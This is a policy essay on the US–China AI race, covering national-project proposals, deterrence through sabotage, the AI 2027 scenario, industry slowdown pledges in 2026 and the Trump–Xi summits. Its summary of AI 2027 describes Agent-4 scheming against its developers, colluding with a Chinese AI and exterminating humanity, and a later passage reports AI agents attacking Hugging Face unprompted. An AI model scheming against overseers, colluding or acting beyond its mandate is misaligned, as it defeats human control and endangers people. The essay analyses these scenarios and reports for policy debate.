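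This works if both governments agree with Tegmark about how hard control is. If American officials think they have a 90% chance of keeping control, they may prefer that risk to a Chinese lead. A reader of his essay thought the main disagreement was here, because people who worry most about losing control tend to think permanent dictatorship unlikely, while Amodei seems to take it much more seriously. The entente can be a reasonable gamble or a terrible one, depending on how likely someone thinks dictatorship is and how feasible they think control is. Arguing for a project on the grounds that superintelligence would be enormously powerful can't settle this, because both sides agree that it would be.

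Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*, though they were less certain of doom. They considered whether racing serves a country's own interests, and argued that it would raise the risk of nuclear instability and leave safety researchers too little time to be effective. The prize may also be smaller than supporters of a race think, since it's doubtful that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They thought cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. Their case is more robust than Katzke and Futerman's because it doesn't assume a decisive advantage, but it depends on cooperation or deterrence being feasible, which supporters of a national project doubt.

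### Deterrence instead of a sprint

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also rejected a Manhattan Project in their *Superintelligence Strategy* of March 2025, although Schmidt and Wang had both warned about losing to China. They thought China would not accept an American monopoly on superintelligence, just as the United States would not accept a Chinese one. A giant computing complex in the desert would be easy to find and attack.

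They described possible attacks of increasing severity, from spying to cyberattacks that quietly ruin training runs to bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They thought governments should use it to deter any one country from trying to dominate the others. Under their plan, countries would still compete, especially in making chips, and would work together to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

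Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Kreps doubts that they can, because much of the progress is in private code and data, which can't be counted like missiles. A government might overestimate its rival and attack needlessly, or underestimate it and act too late. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, noted that fear of a superweapon could lead to a preventive attack even if the weapon were a fantasy. Victims of covert sabotage might also not know whom to blame.

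Hendrycks and his co-authors could be right about the project even if they are wrong about whether deterrence would be stable. Their view of the project requires only that China be able to sabotage it and have a reason to try. Aschenbrenner agreed that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially. This creates a difficult trade-off for him, because a larger lead would give the engineers more time for safety but also give the rival more reason to strike.

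### Would anyone spend the lead?

Even if the United States got a lead, its leaders would have to decide to use it for safety without knowing exactly how large it was.

Suppose a six-month pause would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. American leaders think there is a 75% chance that they are two years ahead, and a 25% chance that they are only three months ahead and that China would win if they paused. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster, pausing carries a 32.5% chance of one or the other, compared with 20% for carrying on. They would therefore carry on, even though they are probably two years ahead. If they consider a Chinese victory half as bad as a disaster, the two choices are equally bad.

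Supporters' rhetoric is therefore a problem. To get a project funded, they say that the free world's survival depends on beating China, and leaders who believe this will be the least willing to pause, however large their lead. Aschenbrenner described almost this situation. His imagined officials see warning signs in their safety tests and consider a three-month delay, then hear that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He wanted serious people in charge but offered no rule for what they should do.

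The evidence is limited and mixed. The Manhattan Project kept going after the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb. On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some training for weeks in 2026 despite close competition, and a merged project would have neither shareholders nor American rivals. But those pauses were much shorter than six months, and the companies didn't think a few weeks' delay would make them lose a war.

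The commissioners don't seem inclined to slow down for safety, even if the US has a lead. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that light regulation didn't worry him, and that he would be more concerned if Americans were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

### Winning against nobody

The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a further problem in a comment that Lovely added to the article on Obsolete. Gwern cited the physicist Steve Hsu, a China hawk who had recently met with Chinese investors, officials and researchers. Hsu found them uninterested in an arms race and quietly confident that China could copy anything important within a few years. Gwern allowed that the United States might easily win a race that China had not joined, and so have AGI a year or so before China. But China would then start racing in earnest, and Gwern asked what the United States would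 do with its year's lead.

They could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until Chinese systems arrived. The first two could start a war, and the last two would give up the lead. The United States faced the same difficulty with the atomic bomb after 1945, and its monopoly lasted four years.

Aschenbrenner's answer is that once it was clear the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China gave up dangerous uses of it. He expects China to accept because it would have no better option. But he dismisses a treaty before that point because each side would fear that the other might cheat, and his own settlement would require China to trust a country that could break its promises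 without fear of the consequences. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have good reason to mobilise or attack before the offer came.

If China really wasn't racing, the project would also have reduced the time for safety research when no rival made that necessary. Superintelligence would arrive sooner, and other governments would know that it was possible.

### A project that doesn't race

Most of the safety benefits that Aschenbrenner wanted come from putting development in a single secure project, and don't require a race. Better security would keep a careless developer from running a stolen model. A merger would stop American companies from weakening their precautions to compete with one another. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumed that the government would take direct control and proposed seven features to make the project safer. A law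 could go further by requiring the project to stop if it failed certain tests, and by leaving that decision to people whose careers didn't depend on beating China.

The safety case for such a project is much better than the case for what the Commission recommended, but it still has serious weaknesses. A slow project would concentrate power almost as much as a fast one, and a single site is easier to attack than several companies' data centres. One frightening intelligence report might also lead officials to abandon the rules for stopping. And a project that promised not to race would look to the Chinese government much like one that was racing, unless the United States let China check what its computers were doing.

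## Can warning of a race help to stop it?

People who warn about an AI race can reply that keeping quiet wouldn't stop one. Companies or governments that want to slow down together have to agree on what each will limit, and they can't do that while denying that they compete. In the assurance game, a country that stops racing alone ends up worse off, so both countries have to stop together, which they can't arrange without talking about the race.

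But people who hear that AI could be catastrophic also learn that it could be powerful. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model, the first prize was worth 10 and the second prize 2. Accelerating against a careful rival was then worth 2, less than its cost of 3, so a country that trusted its rival held back. Suppose a warning leads that country's leaders to believe the first prize is worth 18. Accelerating is then worth 4, more than its cost, so they will race whatever they believe about the rival, unless the warning also raises their estimate of the cost above 4.

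In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, a warning about war slightly reduced support for military AI, but a survey can't show which of these effects would be larger in a head of government.

### Two endings

The best-known warning of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that published it. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates most of its research by mid-2027 and makes progress ten times as fast. China gathers its computing power into one project and steals an OpenBrain model, but stays slightly behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

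In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is so close. Agent-4 gains the trust of the government and the armed forces, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and kills humanity once it no longer needs people. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and brings in outside researchers to help build models whose reasoning people can read. The United States still wins the race and then makes a deal with China.

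Kokotajlo and his colleagues said they were trying to predict the future, not recommend one. They hoped to start a debate about how to reach a better one, and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. They also said they didn't endorse many of the choices in the slowdown ending.

One criticism is that the story makes racing seem normal or inevitable. The two countries race in both endings, and the committee decides only whether the leader is far enough ahead to slow down for a few months. The slowdown ending is close to Aschenbrenner's plan, since the United States pools several companies' computing power, uses part of its lead to work on safety and stays ahead. Neither ending includes an agreement made before the danger is acute. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a friendly reply on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, treats the race ending as the only realistic one and the slowdown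 as "an exercise in hope".

This criticism is partly unfair to a forecast, because leaving out a race the writers thought likely would have misled readers and given nobody a reason to prevent it. It is harder to argue that the date was harmless, since restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems close, and the title put AGI less than three years away. The group later pushed its forecast back, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*.

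In May 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the story and worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Despite his worries, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He might have given the same answer without reading the story, and one interview is weak evidence of the story's effect on policy.

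In July 2026 the group published a follow-up, Plan A, which is much closer to the reply at the start of this section. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it recommends a deal among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Scott Alexander, who helped write both documents, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that its "linchpin" is a joint regulatory regime with China. In the plan, the American government seeks this regime after realising it has no control over events while the race continues.

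Plan A also deals with trust, which a warning alone can't provide. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo described how each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and the checking equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. A secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up. Even so, the planners put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo put the remaining risk of total catastrophe at about 15% if it did.

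### Competitors propose to slow down

Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Dario Amodei thought slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. In September he called for a slowdown, for two reasons. He said that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

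The essay came out four days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both the company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon's post had 172 million views within about a week (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Amodei also warned of a "race to the bottom". Both men used race language to ask for restraint, and neither was describing a race with China.

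Amodei's plan depended on companies in democratic countries agreeing to limits. Competitors who make such agreements risk breaking antitrust law, so he asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, explains that the government would only have to permit these conversations, not take part in them. A US waiver would not have removed the legal risk in Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

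Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Altman also promised to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. But he said pacing didn't mean stopping, and that AI should progress more slowly than it otherwise could. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

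Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs said the companies had "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" the agreement. They cited Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They did not claim that the safety concerns were fake.

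The suit doesn't establish that any such agreement existed. Several executives had endorsed an idea, and some of their companies had worked together on safety, but none had published a joint limit on the speed of development. Whatever the court decides, the suit makes it riskier to speak openly. In an assurance game, companies have to tell each other they are willing to hold back, and the plaintiffs used such statements as evidence of a conspiracy.

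Other critics distrusted the offer because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. These objections have some force even if Amodei is sincere, because an agreement to slow down together tends to keep the leader ahead. They are weaker against evaluators, whose work could expose the leader's failures.

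The White House chose a milder course. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord was voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

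### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The first, in Beijing in May, ended with nothing signed on guardrails (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that their governments then held a first official AI dialogue shortly before the September summit in Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Accounts of the summit differ. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) report that the two countries agreed to create an AI safety channel. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports only that they promised to continue the dialogue and discuss how to notify each other about incidents. The American trade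 representative had said there were "no specific new AI developments".

At their third summit, in Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this second agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work.

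| 2026 | What the parties agreed | What they only described or left open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing summit | Nothing in writing | Guardrails for AI |
| September, AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit outside evaluators | Common limits on the pace of development |
| September, Washington summit | More dialogue and, by most accounts, a safety channel | Xi's call to keep AI "under human control" |
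| September, White House accord | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | Any binding limit |
| November, Shenzhen summit | Reportedly, to establish minimum guardrails and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions | What the guardrails are and who would check them |

The White House also said in September that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to BigGo Finance, they discussed superintelligence in November but did not go into what it meant.

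Amodei had ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next came testing models before release, then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and finally a general slowdown or pause. The summits produced none of these agreements. A working incident channel could still be useful, because a government that learns quickly that an attack came from a runaway AI is less likely to blame its rival.

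### Did race talk get in the way?

These talks show that describing AI as a race doesn't make cooperation impossible. The Trump administration had declared a race fourteen months before the September summit and was still tightening chip controls just before the one in November. Presidents Biden and Xi had similarly agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a few days before the congressional commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI.

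The weaker claim that the race narrative keeps cooperation shallow is still plausible. In August 2026, David Sacks argued that an agency to test AI models would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). The United States had not tested this prediction by offering to adopt matching constraints. At the Washington summit a month later, Xi publicly urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). Xi's remarks don't prove that China would accept limits, but they gave Washington a reason to ask whether it would.

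Incidents and rising capability explain the timing better than a change in language does. American officials talked about a race before both the May and September summits. The attack on Hugging Face came between the two summits, as did signs that AI was speeding up AI research. These same developments changed Amodei's mind. But the governments were also negotiating over tariffs, farm goods and coal, and a second meeting often produces more than a first. To separate these explanations, we would need to know what the negotiators said in private.

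Incidents still depend partly on warnings to have an effect, because somebody has to tell people about them. The warnings of September 2026 were easier to check than earlier talk of a Chinese sprint. Coxon and Amodei described what their own industry was doing, and outside investigators had examined the Hugging Face attack, whereas Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project rested on things he had "heard". A warning that others can check is less likely to start a mistaken race.

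Amodei's proposals also kept some of the old race narrative. He argued that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and in November he still wanted to maintain export controls. Anthropic has separately published scenarios for 2028 in which it urges America and its allies not to waste their advantage over China.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. In the assurance game, suppose a deal that froze the American lead were worth 1.5 to China instead of 4. China gets 2 when both countries race, so it would refuse. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions. If the threat reduced China's payoff from racing to 1, China would do better by accepting, although it might see the threat as proof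 that the Americans were trying to win. A fairer deal would avoid this risk, but American leaders who believe the winner takes everything won't want to offer one.

### Other words for the contest

Replacing the word "race" may change little if the word isn't driving policy. In the Brookings discussion, David Edelman called it more of an after-the-fact rationalisation in the United States, though he thought it was more deeply rooted in China. If he is right about Washington, officials who gave up the word would justify the same subsidies and light regulation in other ways. A new framing, like the alternatives Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh offered in 2018, matters only if it changes what people expect to gain or lose.

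The most popular alternative is competition over adoption. Edelman said that power comes from spreading AI through the economy, and that while Americans look at benchmarks, the Chinese "are wiring the factory floor". The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, prefers "win the AI future" to "winning the AI race" because there is no clear finish. Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence, so he doubts that either country would get a decisive strategic advantage.

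This framing can change incentives if leaders believe Wang's claim about the prize. In Abraham and colleagues' model, suppose the second prize is worth 7 instead of 2, because the country that comes second can still use AI throughout its economy. A country then gains only 0.75 by accelerating against a careful rival, before counting the downsides of racing. Even if those downsides amounted to only 1, a country that trusted its rival would hold back.

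But adoption can also become a race. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* predicts that the contest will depend on who can "innovate and drive global adoption fastest", and calls the AI race "America's to lose". A government that wants the whole world to use its models quickly has a reason to oppose lengthy tests. Adoption framing also does little to reduce the risk of AI that nobody can control, except by making such AI less urgent to build.

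Describing AI as a shared hazard addresses that danger directly. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, drawing on arms control between countries that didn't trust each other, and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. If the US and Chinese governments both believed in the hazard, each would see racing as more dangerous. Inspections would then give them a reason to trust each other, which describing the hazard as shared can't do. Neither government has agreed to give such a body power over its companies.

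Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggested judging AI as we judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. But airlines avoid crashes because they would lose passengers and face lawsuits, and because regulators can ground their planes, not because of how people describe the industry. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested that governments make AI companies more responsible for the risks of their technology. Like the pressures on airlines, this would change what a company gains by hurrying, whether or not its executives still thought they were in a race.

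In 2025, Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment described the race differently, remarking that AI itself was winning it. The remark usefully moves attention from which country is ahead to whether either can manage what it builds. But by itself it changes only how the race is described. An official who accepts it might conclude that both countries should slow down, or that the United States must hurry to build an AI it can control before China builds one that it can't control.
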